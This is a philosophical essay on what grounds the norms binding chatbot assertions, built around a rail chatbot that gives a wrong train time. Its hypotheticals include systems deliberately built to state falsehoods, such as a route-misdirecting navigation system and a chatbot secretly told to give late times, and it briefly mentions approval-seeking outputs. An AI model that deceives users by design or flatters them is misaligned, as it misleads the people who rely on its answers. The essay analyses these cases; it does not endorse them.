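# What Grounds the Norms That Bind Machine-Generated Statements

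## What does it mean for a chatbot's statement to break a norm?

An assertion is the speech act of presenting a claim to someone as true, as when a person tells a traveller that the station is closed. Most philosophers of language hold that assertions are subject to norms, or standards for what a speaker ought to say, and that a hearer may fairly complain when a speaker falls short of them. Chatbots now produce a great deal of text that looks just like assertion. When some of it turns out to be false, people say that the chatbot got something wrong, even if they doubt that it believes or intends anything. This is puzzling, since a complaint about a false statement is usually a complaint about somebody who lied, was careless, or ought to have known better.

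Suppose a rail company runs a chatbot for its passengers. One evening a passenger asks when the last train leaves, and the chatbot answers 23:40. The last train leaves at 23:10, so the passenger misses it. No component failed and nobody tampered with the system. The company asked for accurate answers when it ordered the chatbot. Engineers then tuned the underlying model on passengers' ratings, which made the kinds of replies they liked more frequent. The company kept earlier versions in service, and based the present one on them, because they reduced missed trains. Passengers plan their evenings by the chatbot's answers.

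The answer "23:40" can be false only if it means something, and whether it does is open to challenge. On fairly orthodox assumptions, words get their meaning in use from a speaker's intentions, which chatbots probably lack. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite view, that chatbot outputs express propositions and so can be true or false. Part of the case is that developers already rely on this. They want models to be honest, in the sense of not fabricating information, and nobody can measure that without treating outputs as true or false. An opponent could reply that developers are speaking loosely. Still, the passenger's complaint plainly makes sense, and it makes sense only if the answer was false.

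### What the norm of assertion requires

The modern debate starts from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's 1996 proposal that a single rule governs assertion, with the form "One must: assert p only if p has C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out the main candidates for C. Williamson's own is knowledge, so speakers may assert only what they know. The truth norm is less demanding and permits any assertion that is true. A third, the justification or reasonable-belief norm, permits a speaker to assert whatever it would be reasonable for her to believe, even if it is false.

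Two examples show how the three norms differ. Suppose a lottery has taken place but nobody has seen the result, and someone tells a ticket-holder "Your ticket did not win" purely because of the odds. The statement is almost certainly true and well supported, yet it seems improper, and the knowledge norm explains why: the speaker doesn't know it. Now suppose a man tells a friend that he has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it. He breaches both the truth norm and the knowledge norm, although most people would not blame him. Defenders of those norms reply by distinguishing what a rule requires from what a speaker could reasonably think it required. On their view, the cat owner broke the rule but has an excuse. Their opponents suspect that this distinction merely protects the theory, but the idea of a breach without blame matters here because a machine's false statement may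 be a similar case.

Experiments have not settled the matter. John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she owns one. Most said no, which favours a truth or knowledge norm. Markus Kneer, and separately Reuter and Brössel, asked instead whether such statements were permissible or appropriate, and most participants accepted them. Marsili and Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which can refer to what would serve a person's aims or to what a person is obliged to do. When they worded the question to ask only about obligations, the answers favoured a justification norm. The same ambiguity affects how we talk about machines. "The chatbot should have answered 23:10" may mean only that this answer would have got the passenger home.

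The three norms give different results for the rail chatbot. Its false answer breaks both the truth norm and the knowledge norm. But if chatbots cannot know anything, the correct answer would break the knowledge norm too, unless someone else's knowledge can count. Whether the false answer breaks the reasonable-belief norm depends on the details. If the company had rescheduled the train that afternoon to leave earlier and the official timetable still showed 23:40, anyone consulting the timetable could reasonably have believed it, so the answer might not break this norm.

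Some philosophers think the search for C rests on a mistake. In *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, Greenberg argues that general norms on action already explain what is wrong with bad assertions. To assert something sincerely is to act on a belief, and one ought not to act on beliefs that are defective in truth, evidence or knowledge. The lottery statement is therefore wrong in the same way as any other action on such a belief. Peter Pagin had proposed a moral version, in which the speaker misleads the hearer by posing as someone who knows. Greenberg rejects it because the fault in the lottery case seems to concern the speaker's evidence and not her morals.

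Some evidence supports a special norm. In the two experiments of *The distinctive “should” of assertability*, participants read a short story, judged whether a character should make an assertion, and rated the assertion for truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Truth predicted their judgments best. This result counts against reducing the standard to morals or manners. It is weaker evidence against Greenberg, whose general norm is itself epistemic. The question participants answered also contained the same ambiguous "should".

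Greenberg's sceptical explanation requires an agent that acts on a belief. If the rail chatbot has no beliefs, the general norm does not apply to it, and the fault must lie with people who do act on beliefs, such as the managers who put the chatbot into service because they believed it was reliable.

### Content and ground

The content of a norm is what it requires, such as "say only what is true". Its ground is the fact that explains why it applies. "Drive on the left" is the content of a British traffic rule, and an act of legislation is its ground. Two people can agree about a norm's content but disagree about its ground, or the other way round.

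Nearly all of the debate about C concerns its content. *Which Kind of Norm?*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, discusses the question of ground, which is what makes a norm binding on speakers when they assert, if any norm does bind them. It treats this as a basic problem for the whole approach. One possible answer is that people collectively accept the norm. Theorists disagree so badly about what the norm is that this acceptance would have to be tacit and inaccessible to introspection. Another answer is that assertion has its norm by nature, whatever speakers think, but then it is hard to see how this fact could influence anyone's speech. A third is that each speaker has a norm of her own, but then people would systematically misread one another, and as far as anyone can tell they don't.

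Williamson thinks the search for a deeper explanation of assertion's rule is "pointless", because assertion could not have had a different rule, any more than chess could have let bishops move along the ranks and still been chess. Brian Ball disagrees in *On the Normativity of Speech Acts*, and looks for the rule's ground in what assertions do in the normal cases that keep the practice of asserting alive. Even if Williamson is right about people, his answer offers little help with machines, because it supplies a norm only for assertions, and philosophers dispute whether a chatbot's outputs are assertions. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds weighty considerations both for and against the claim that some of them are, which it calls the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion. If the outputs merely resemble assertions, no norm comes with them automatically, and something else has to supply one.

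Several things in the rail example might make giving the right time a requirement. The company asked for accuracy, which gives the chatbot a design function, something its makers intend it to do. The chatbot answers in the company's name, so its answers may be proxy speech, which one party produces but which counts as another's. Earlier versions reduced missed trains, the chatbot was tuned on ratings, and passengers rely on its answers. Ordinarily, all of these may favour giving the right time, and then nobody needs to ask which of them makes it a requirement. But they can also favour different answers. For example, a passenger who rates an answer before going to the station is rating something other than its truth, so tuning on ratings could favour a wrong time.

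*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich 2026) shows that much can be said about a norm's content without settling who, if anyone, is speaking. Its main example is a citizen who asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that in such high-stakes matters, a machine may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". This rule is stricter than a knowledge norm or a reasonable-belief norm, since both let a speaker assert things on indirect grounds without having to present them. It also does not depend on whether language models can assert. Jülich defends the rule on the grounds that verdicts that enter public life carry power, and power has to be answerable to the people it affects. One could accept the rule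 but reject this reason for it, or accept the reason but think a looser rule would satisfy it.

### Judging an output and directing an agent

A norm can prescribe what an agent should do, or it can set a standard for whether something is good or defective. Ichikawa (2024), in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, finds both kinds in the work of Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion. Their regulative norm permits speakers to assert only what they know. Under their evaluative norm, an assertion is good, roughly, when it is disposed to give hearers knowledge under normal conditions. To adapt an example of Ichikawa's, a good sweater keeps its wearer warm, but the sweater has no obligation to do so.

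Evaluative norms suit machines much better than regulative ones, because a thing can fall short of a standard it could never follow. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a similar distinction. People who talk to each other keep score of who has committed to what and who is entitled to those commitments. They assess a model's outputs as part of this scorekeeping, but the model keeps no score and so has no normative standing of its own. On this view, the answer "23:40" is defective, but it does not follow that the chatbot had a duty to answer otherwise.

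The standard for good outputs might nonetheless generate a rule for someone. Kelp and Simion think that in human assertion the evaluative norm explains the regulative one. It makes sense to impose a rule where reliability matters, where some ways of producing the thing are more reliable than others, and where the producers are human beings who dislike criticism. Criticism keeps speakers in line because they dislike it. There is no obvious reason to think that a chatbot dislikes criticism, though the company may well. So even if this derivation works for human speakers, a standard for the chatbot's answers would yield a rule for the people who run the chatbot before it yielded one for the chatbot.

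### Williams's machine

In *Deciding to believe*, Bernard Williams (1973) imagined a machine with inner states that function something like beliefs and a mechanism that prints them out (quoted at length in Freiman and Miller 2020, *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*). Because the printout comes directly from the machine's state, a mismatch between them means that something has gone mechanically wrong, which is "merely a case of breakdown". The machine cannot be trying to make anyone believe what it takes to be false, since its builders gave it no way to do that. Williams concluded that "assertion" belongs in heavy scare quotes when applied to such a machine because, in his view, the ordinary concept involves deciding to say something that may or may not mirror what one believes.

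But even "breakdown" is a term of appraisal. A machine breaks down relative to what it does when it works, so Williams's machine is already subject to a functional norm. A thing meets such a norm by doing what it is for and fails it by malfunctioning, as a stopped clock does. If Williams is right, the machine is not subject to the further standard that speakers violate when they lie.

The rail chatbot does not fit the description very well, because by stipulation nothing broke. If the model has an inner state corresponding to "23:40", the screen displayed that state correctly and the error arose earlier. If it has no such state, there was nothing for the output to mismatch. The answer was false in either case, so a mismatch between state and output cannot be what was wrong with it. We have to find some other standard that the answer failed to meet, or concede that nothing failed and the passenger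 was unlucky.

Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler object to Williams for a different reason. They think machines can be insincere, because a designer can deliberately program a truth-reporting machine to report falsehoods. Freiman and Miller give everyday examples. A call centre's recording that "your call is third in line" may give a number chosen to keep callers from hanging up, as an engineer in the business told them, and car makers build speedometers to read high. Nickel and Wheeler also hold that a machine must be capable of insincerity to make assertions. Freiman and Miller think this condition is too strong. At an airport, sometimes an employee announces a gate change live over the loudspeaker and sometimes a computer does. The two announcements sound the same, serve the same function, and give travellers knowledge for the same reason. That the employee could have lied seems a poor reason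 to call only the employee's announcement an assertion.

### Freiman and Miller's definition

Their alternative is quasi-assertion, which they also call quasi-testimony because they use "assertion" and "testimony" interchangeably. A quasi-assertion is roughly a machine output that resembles an assertion and is subject to similar standards. The term does not imply that machines assert as people do. The full definition has several parts, each relative to a context of use.

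The output must be linguistic. Photographs, ultrasound images and heart traces do not qualify, though a date stamped on a photograph does.

The machine's makers must have designed and built it to produce the output in a way that resembles testimony closely enough in the user's experience that she can take it in much as she would a person's remark. Chatbots meet this condition more easily than any machine available to Freiman and Miller in 2020. The definition refers to a machine designed to produce "this output", but no engineer wrote or foresaw the sentence about the 23:40 train. Presumably it is enough that the engineers built the chatbot to produce answers of that kind.

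Finally, the statement must be "in conformity with an epistemic norm". That norm must be parasitic on, or sufficiently similar to, the norm that governs human testimony in the same context, or would govern it if a person were speaking. For the rail chatbot, the relevant norm is the one that governs what a clerk at the enquiry desk tells passengers.

Freiman and Miller add that machine assertion differs from human assertion: it is not playful, it follows scripts, its errors are of a different kind (a computer once charged a motorist 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol), and no being with moral worth produces it. They tied these differences to the technology of the day. Chatbots now joke and change the subject easily, so the points about playfulness and scripts no longer hold. The point about moral worth has not become outdated in the same way, and it bears on whether a machine could be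 to blame for anything.

Taken literally, the conformity clause seems to make it impossible to break the norm. Suppose the norm is truth and each individual output must conform to it. Then "23:40" does not conform, so it is not a quasi-assertion and cannot be one that broke a norm. The answer "23:10", from the same program in the same words, would have been a quasi-assertion. The passenger could not have known whether the answer on the screen was a quasi-assertion until she reached the platform. Switching to a reasonable-belief norm does not help. Some false outputs would then count as quasi-assertions, but only those that do not break the norm.

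Perhaps a machine makes quasi-assertions only if it generally conforms to their norm. A dependable chatbot could then break the norm occasionally, but the least reliable machines could not break it at all. A chatbot that usually gave the wrong time would not be making quasi-assertions, so their norm would not apply to it. The same might be true of the call-centre recording, which is false by design.

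Freiman and Miller cannot have wanted either result. They note that a photograph's timestamp can be false, yet they treat it as equivalent to a person testifying to the date. They also write of the norms "under which the output is produced", which suggests that the output must be subject to the norms, not that it must satisfy them. Williamson's followers are careful to draw this distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, an assertion is characterised by being subject to the norm, and an assertion that violates the norm is still an assertion. The obvious repair is to replace "in conformity with" in the definition with "subject to". The false answer then counts as a bad quasi-assertion.

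The amended version has one advantage over Williamson's account of assertion. Critics such as John MacFarlane complain that defining assertion by its norms leaves out what sort of act it is, and that hearers recognise an assertion before they judge it. Quasi-assertion also has the resemblance condition, so a passenger can recognise that she has received something very like a statement before anyone asks what standards apply to it.

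But the repaired definition requires that an output be subject to a norm, so it assumes that the norm applies and cannot also explain why. Calling the norm "parasitic" on human testimony suggests what it requires, roughly whatever the clerk at the desk would have to live up to, but doesn't identify the fact that extends the clerk's standard to a program. Freiman and Miller hint at such a fact when they describe quasi-trust, an attitude of users that rests on both holding a machine to a standard and predicting what it will do. Whether this attitude can create the standard, or only responds to one that already exists, is a separate question.

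### Four questions for a proposed ground

The following questions apply to any fact proposed as the ground of the chatbot's norm, whether it concerns designers, companies, histories, training or users.

1. Does it make the false answer a failure? Tree rings can mislead a careless botanist without getting anything wrong, whereas a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high has failed. A ground must put the answer "23:40" on the thermometer's side of that line, and must do so although every part of the system worked as built. If the only standard were high ratings, a false answer that pleased the passenger at the time would meet it.

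2. Does the norm survive a designer who wants false answers? Suppose the rail company had secretly ordered its chatbot to name a late train so that passengers would stay longer in the station bar. Most people would say that the answers were then worse, and certainly not that they had become correct. Nickel's talk of insincere machines assumes as much, since a designer can flout a norm only if it still applies.

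3. What content does it give the norm? It might require truth, or knowledge on somebody's part, or good evidence, or something closer to Jülich's certificates. A ground need not select just one of these. As Ichikawa observes, whoever accepts a knowledge norm is thereby committed to a justification norm too, on the usual assumption that knowledge requires justification, and a practice can have many rules at once. Truth may also enter as the aim of an assertion, so that a false one is unsuccessful without being forbidden. But a ground that yields no definite content cannot tell the passenger what she was entitled to expect.

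4. Whom does it bind, and to whom is the duty owed? The norm might bind the chatbot, its engineers or the company, or it might bind nobody and serve only to grade outputs. Among people, a false assertion is more than a poor performance. On one influential account the speaker gives her audience a right to criticise her if the claim is false, and Ball suggests that someone who asserts without knowledge arguably wrongs the hearer. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents responsibility for speech as directed in this way, from one party to another, and argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap where the responsible party should be. The chatbot itself then looks like the best candidate, which leaves a choice between denying that it speaks at all and widening the notion of responsibility to include it. A ground might also yield a standard with no duty attached: a stopped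 clock fails, and owes the time to nobody.

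## Do the designer's intentions set the norms?

The simplest explanation of what was wrong with "23:40" is that the rail company ordered a chatbot that would give accurate times, and this one gave an inaccurate time. On this view, an output is defective when it departs from what the makers meant the system to do. The machine doesn't need to have beliefs, because the view relies only on the makers' intentions. The view also explains how Williams's printing machine could break down, since its builders meant it to print what its inner states contained.

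### Design functions

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, explain how design can set a standard for an artifact, though they do not think design is the only source of norms. In terms of design, a knife functions properly when it works as its designer intended. An artifact can have a design function without ever fulfilling it, as the exhibits in the Museum of Failed Inventions show. So even the first chatbot, which had no track record, could have malfunctioned.

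"What the designer intended" can mean the designer's goal, such as telling passengers the right time, or the plan for reaching it, such as tuning a model on passengers' ratings. The rail chatbot carried out the plan perfectly but failed to achieve the goal, so whether its answer departed from its designers' intentions depends on which we mean.

Philosophers of technology have tried to explain how intentions like these could matter to anyone besides the designer. In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from use plans. A use plan is a series of actions, some involving the artifact, by which a user can reach a goal. On their account, designers shape objects and also work out use plans, which they communicate to users. A passenger's plan is to type a question, read the time and reach the platform before then. The plan works only if the time shown is correct, so someone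 who follows it properly has grounds to expect a true answer.

In *Public Artifacts, Intentions, and Norms* (2014), Amie Thomasson stresses that the makers of many artifacts intend people to recognise that the artifacts are to be used or treated in certain ways. Someone who builds a park bench, for example, intends passers-by to see that they may sit on it. On this view, the maker's intention already refers to norms that a public can understand.

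### The coffee retailer

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to make it misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the retailer's shops. The software may work out the fastest route correctly and then display a different one. Williams treated any such mismatch between a machine's inner state and its output as a breakdown, but this system is working as designed, and any explanation of the mismatch has to mention the engineers' intentions. Nickel concludes that the system's statements are insincere, in a sense that is parasitic on ordinary assertion, because they depart from the norm of truthfulness by design.

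This verdict is plausible, but the designers' intentions alone cannot support it. The engineers meant the system to send drivers past coffee shops, and it does, so by that standard every misdirection is a success. To find a fault, Nickel needs the system to have the function of stating the fastest route. He describes the designer as "aware that the machine has this function" while programming it to fall short. But the designer can be aware of the function only if the machine already has it. This designer did not choose the function and is working against it. Nickel's only remark about where the norm comes from is that "existing systems are held to this norm", which is a fact about the people who hold them to it.

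A defender of the design view can reply that the engineers also want drivers to take the device for an ordinary navigation system, since otherwise nobody would follow its directions. In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, the engineers communicate one plan to drivers (follow the directions and arrive soonest) and keep another to themselves. In Thomasson's terms, they intend the public to recognise the device as subject to the norms for navigation systems. On either account, the device fails by a standard that its makers invoked.

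I think this reply works, but it gives the designer a smaller role. Someone who enters a marathon chooses to be subject to its rules but has no say in what they are. Similarly, by passing their device off as a navigation system, the engineers subjected it to a standard drivers already apply to such systems, and they cannot waive that standard by privately wanting something else. If drivers had never expected these systems to give the fastest route, it is hard to see what standard the engineers would have invoked.

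### Meaning from design

Samuel Wheeler (not the Billy Wheeler who wrote with Nickel) gives designers a larger role. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* he argues that a chatbot's sentences have meaning and truth value because of what its programmers intended. If so, "23:40" would have been neither true nor false without designers.

Wheeler's opponent, Steffen Koch, thinks that names in a model's output refer through chains of communication of the kind Saul Kripke described. Someone who has picked up the name "Einstein" from other people can use it to refer to Einstein, even if her only belief about him is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb. Koch holds that a model joins such chains through the texts in its training data. Wheeler replies that training uses those texts as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about anybody, much as someone might count the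 "and"s in a shelf of philosophy books without considering what the sentences mean.

Yet Wheeler thinks that marks really have a truth value when they originate in the right kind of purpose. A thermostat that reads 70.3 degrees displays a truth, although it intends nothing, because its makers designed it to state truths. The makers of a language model likewise designed it to give true answers, and used human writing to do it. On his view, the model's outputs therefore differ from the marks on a sheep's liver, which a diviner can interpret as true or false. An accidental duplicate of the model, with no designers and no training on human writing, would produce the same strings of words without stating anything.

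The thermostat example shows where Wheeler's argument needs repair. Suppose a landlord orders a thermostat that reads three degrees too high, so that tenants will turn the heating down. Its display is false even though nobody designed it to state truths, and the trick works only if tenants read the display as a temperature. The intention that gives the display its meaning must therefore concern how people will read it, and honest and dishonest designers can share that intention. With this change, Wheeler's argument may well explain why "23:40" is false, but it does not explain why the chatbot should have avoided falsehood. If a chatbot wrote the same sentence in a story about a railway, its falsity would not be a fault. To derive a norm, Wheeler needs the further intention to produce truths, which the landlord and the coffee retailer lack.

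### Intentions in writing

Outsiders usually have to guess what designers intended, but some AI companies publish their intentions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Model Spec as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The current version, from 29 October 2026, is based on five values for models: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and transparent, supporting people's own agency and acting with care.

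Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the honesty value as requiring a model to be truthful about its own knowledge, actions and uncertainty. This requirement differs from accuracy. If the rail chatbot's model contained the time 23:40 and expressed no doubt because it registered none, its answer was arguably honest in this sense but still false. The false time is better classed as a failure of care, which includes doing work that people can rely on. OpenAI (2025) drew a similar distinction in the October 2025 version, which listed wrong medication doses among "execution errors", cases in which the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out.

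Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The constitution's honesty standard exempts what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as those Claude makes when arguing as devil's advocate or playing a character. So it applies to what Claude puts forward as true in its own voice, which is close to the ordinary notion of assertion. Mowshowitz reports in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic's reasons for wanting Claude to be honest include honesty's central place in human ethics and Claude's position and influence in society.

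OpenAI's reasons are more about usefulness. It calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and explains this as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Honesty presumably serves that aim, since people can't pursue much if their information is false.

These reasons for honesty do not include the company's wish for it. If honesty matters because of its place in human ethics, or because people need the truth to run their lives, it would seem to matter even if Anthropic or OpenAI had not asked for it. The designers seem to want honesty because they already accept it as a standard.

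A defender could answer with the traffic rule. Parliament had reasons for making people drive on one side of the road, but the legislation, not those reasons, grounds the rule. Similarly, a company might have excellent reasons for requiring honesty, and its decision might still be what makes honesty a requirement. But Parliament has authority over the drivers its rule binds and protects. A company has authority over how it builds its models, and perhaps over its customers by contract, but it has no obvious authority to decide what a stranger is entitled to expect from an answer.

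In the Spec, OpenAI also intends the model to meet standards that OpenAI did not write. According to Newsroom America's summary, care includes following relevant social and professional norms. For a rail enquiry service, those would include whatever norms govern the clerk at the desk.

Companies can revise their stated intentions, too. Mowshowitz notes that in the October 2026 update, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, and dropped whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. If a future update dropped honesty and care, OpenAI's models would have a different design function, but giving a wrong train time would surely still be a mistake.

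Models often fall short of these documents, but this does not count against the design view, because any standard must allow for failure. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. This gap does show that we should not infer a company's intentions from its models' behaviour.

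### Bad design

Simion and Kelp describe a cancer-diagnosis system whose flawed design leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. The system works as designed, but it is still supposed to recognise those tumours. In a second version, the design includes a line that makes the system crash whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour. If the design plan set the standard, both systems would be as trustworthy as one that finds the tumours.

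The objection arises from Simion and Kelp's discussion of Katherine Hawley, who argued that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Machines don't commit themselves to anything, but one might say that they acquire commitments from their designers' intentions. Hawley held that taking on a role commits people to taking on further commitments. A defender could extend this to machines by saying that anything of the kind "cancer diagnostic AI" ought to have a design that lets it find simple tumours. Simion and Kelp answer that this further requirement cannot come from design, because design plans belong to particular products rather than general kinds. They look for its source in the kind's history instead, and hold that functions that come from this history override design functions.

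The difference between end and plan considerably weakens the first version. If a team wanted to detect cancer but drew up a poor plan, each missed tumour is a failure relative to its end. The second version is harder to answer if the team added the line on purpose, perhaps to embarrass the hospital. Their end then gives no grounds for calling the crash a failure, and the defender has to say, as with the coffee retailer, that the team presented the system as a diagnostic tool and so placed it under the standard for such tools. That standard belongs to the kind, and Simion and Kelp argue that nobody designed the kind.

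### Divided intentions and unforeseen uses

A chatbot often has two makers, the company that trained the model and the deployer that built a service on it. (OpenAI calls deployers who use its models "developers".) Suppose the rail company instructs its chatbot to name late trains, while the company that trained the model wants truthful answers. The design view then needs a way to decide whose intention counts.

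OpenAI's chain of command might provide one. The October 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority, and instructions at the root level override those at the system level, followed by developer, user and guideline. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 update. But the ranking may favour the deployer. "Do not lie" was a user-level rule in the February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz discussed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and the October 2025 version let both developers and users explicitly override defaults at that level. If the rule still has that status, OpenAI intends developers to be able to override it. OpenAI's usage policies might forbid the rail company to do so. In that case the company has broken OpenAI's terms, but it is still unclear why the passenger's complaint should depend on them.

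The defender can say that the chain of command settles what the system is designed to do, all things considered, and that the view was never meant to do more. But then the standard varies with the supplier. If the rail company switched to a rival model whose maker did not let deployers override honesty, the same false answer to the same question would change from a success to a failure. Passengers could not tell that the standard had changed, since, as OpenAI acknowledges, users may not know what instructions a developer has given.

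Other uses have no specific intention behind them. A wheelchair user might ask the rail chatbot whether the station lift is working, although nobody planned for questions about lifts. A false "yes" would be a serious failure. The defender can reasonably reply that intentions can be general. A dictionary's publisher intends it to be accurate without thinking about each word. OpenAI has such general intentions, since the updated Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, says that a model's capabilities matter most in "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate".

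The reply is weaker when people put a system to a new kind of use. Suppose engineers build a model to invent realistic timetables for a railway game. Travellers in a region without a published timetable find that it is usually right and start to plan journeys by it. The engineers intended the timetables only to be plausible, so if a wrong time ever becomes a failure, something other than design has made it one. The design view would apply again if the engineers adopted the new purpose, but they could do so after travellers had relied on the model for years.

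### Faults in designers and faults in answers

Part of the view's appeal may come from confusing a norm on designers with a norm on outputs. "Engineers ought to build chatbots that give true answers" applies to people's conduct, whereas "The chatbot's answers ought to be true" applies to what the machine produces. Either norm can be breached without breaching the other. On some mornings the fastest route happens to go past a coffee shop, so the navigation system's statement is true, but the engineers have behaved no better. And a careful team with honest aims may still build a system that occasionally gives a wrong time.

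Nickel's charge of insincerity is mostly against the designers, and it depends heavily on whether they intended to deceive drivers. But the norm against deceiving drivers applies to those intentions, so they can hardly be its ground. Engineers who intend to mislead drivers still have a duty not to mislead them. If designers' intentions ground any norm, it must be the one used to grade outputs.

### The rail chatbot

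In the original rail case, the view makes the false answer a failure if the company's end sets the standard, because the company asked for accuracy and "23:40" was inaccurate. The result is less clear if the engineers' plan sets the standard, because they tuned the model on ratings and a passenger might have rated the answer highly. OpenAI warns in the updated Spec against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The company's end is the better standard, since the engineers used ratings only to give the company what it had ordered.

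In the simple form of the view, the norm against false answers no longer applies to a chatbot whose designer wants them. If the company had secretly ordered its chatbot to give late times so that passengers would fill the station bar, "23:40" would have been what it wanted and would have broken no norm. In the amended form, the answer still breaks the norm because the company presents the chatbot as a rail enquiry service. This explanation relies on what passengers already expect of such services.

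The view explains the content of the norms well. Designers can make their requirements as precise as they like, and here the company's order yields a truth norm. A chatbot built only to meet the honesty value in OpenAI's Spec would be subject to something closer to a norm of sincerity, which allows for honest error. Such documents are a sensible guide to what a particular system should do. But they differ between companies, and a passenger's entitlement to a correct time does not seem to depend on them.

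The design view is weakest at explaining whom the norm binds and to whom anything is owed. If the answer was defective because the company did not get what it ordered, the company is the one that can complain, and it can complain to its engineers. The design view implies that the chatbot failed, but since the passenger ordered nothing, it gives her no more standing to object than anyone else who happened to read the screen.

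## Does a chatbot inherit the duties of the company it speaks for?

The passenger who missed her train had asked the rail company a question, though she had ordered nothing from the engineers, and she would probably complain that the company told her the wrong time. Defenders of the proxy view think this complaint is literally correct. They hold that when a chatbot answers for a company, the company makes the assertion and is subject to the ordinary norms of assertion.

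On the proxy view, the chatbot supplies the words of an utterance and the company supplies its force, which is what a speaker does with the words. For example, someone may say "The last train leaves at 23:40" to inform a traveller, to rehearse a play or to test a microphone.

### Bart, Lisa and the spokesperson

Nickel, who first proposed the view for machines, compares them to a child on an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the prices or brands, so he leaves those details to her. Lisa needs only enough language skill to make this purchase, but if anyone asks "Why did you buy whole wheat flour?", Bart has to answer. A machine could likewise speak for a person or company within a narrow range of tasks, although Nickel thinks it "absurd" to hold the machine itself accountable for an assertion.

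Unlike Lisa, then, the machine cannot speak for itself, so if no principal stands behind its words, nobody is responsible for them. To avoid this, Nickel suggests that law or convention may need to assign responsibility to whoever deploys the machine. The utterance would then get its force from that party. But if the rail company asserted "23:40" only because a law or convention already made it responsible for the chatbot's answers, the assertion cannot explain that responsibility, and the law or convention is what grounds the norm. The proxy view is a separate proposal only if something else makes the company the speaker.

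Authorisation might ground the norms that bind a chatbot's statements. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* explains that for a human spokesperson to speak for a principal, the principal must designate the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the general arrangement and know whom the principal has chosen. Like a twenty-dollar bill, a spokesperson can do the job only because people accept that role. Once the role is in place, what the spokesperson says commits the principal just as if he had said it himself, even if he is asleep or dead, and even if the spokesperson doesn't believe it. For example, when Richard Nixon's spokesman said that nobody had put a certain decision before Nixon, any lie was Nixon's.

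Companies complicate this because it is unclear what a company believes. Ludwig imagines a chess club that will meet at the library if the location is central, the time convenient and the facilities adequate. A different third of the members doubts each condition, so a two-thirds majority votes that each is met, and the club announces that the library meets all three, though no member believes this. Ludwig still counts the announcement as sincere, provided the members are jointly committed to acting on it. So the rail company may be able to assert that the last train leaves at 23:40 even though none of its employees believes it.

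### From tax letters to talking machines

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, consider simpler cases before turning to machines. A recording transmits an assertion that somebody has already made. The rail chatbot is different, because nobody had said that the train left at 23:40 until the chatbot produced the sentence. Conditional assertions are closer to the chatbot's case. Suppose someone asserts in October 2020 that if Joe Biden wins the presidential election, he will tackle the pandemic. When he wins, she is committed to the claim that he will tackle it, although she never asserted that outright.

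Institutions take on many such commitments at once. A state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from everyone who earns $50,000, including people no official has heard of. Green and Michel describe a letter telling a Missouri taxpayer that she paid $1,234, owed $1,432 and must send the remaining $198. The official who writes it turns the state's standing commitment into an actual demand. In their view, it is enough that the official has the state's authority and stays within its commitments, without the elaborate intentions about the reader's mind that philosophers usually require for speech acts.

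They then replace the official with machines. Traffic I, an automated system that posts 50-euro fines to speeding drivers, conveys information but in their view does not assert anything, because it has no objectives. RobotCop, an imaginary patrol robot, questions drivers and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that its behaviour is flexible enough to justify crediting it with beliefs and objectives, and that its statements are speech acts on the police department's behalf. They claim only that such a machine is technologically possible.

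The requirement to stay within the principal's commitments makes it hard to attribute false answers to the company. The rail company's commitments about trains are presumably in its timetable, which gives 23:10, so the answer "23:40" fell outside them. The argument therefore shows that the company asserts the chatbot's correct answers, but leaves open whether it also asserts the false ones. Freiman and Miller's definition of quasi-assertion had a similar flaw. Green and Michel can reply that their condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but they still need some other reason to attribute the false answer to the company.

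Their own conditional cases suggest how a company could be bound by its chatbot's answers. The company might commit itself in advance to something like "If our chatbot gives you a time, take it that we are giving you that time." This commitment depends on what the chatbot says, not on the timetable, so a false answer triggers it just as a true one does.

### What the view gains

On the proxy view, a rail company that answers customers by chatbot is subject to the same norms as when its clerks answered the telephone. Because these norms apply to the company rather than the program, proponents of the view don't have to explain how a standard for people came to extend to programs.

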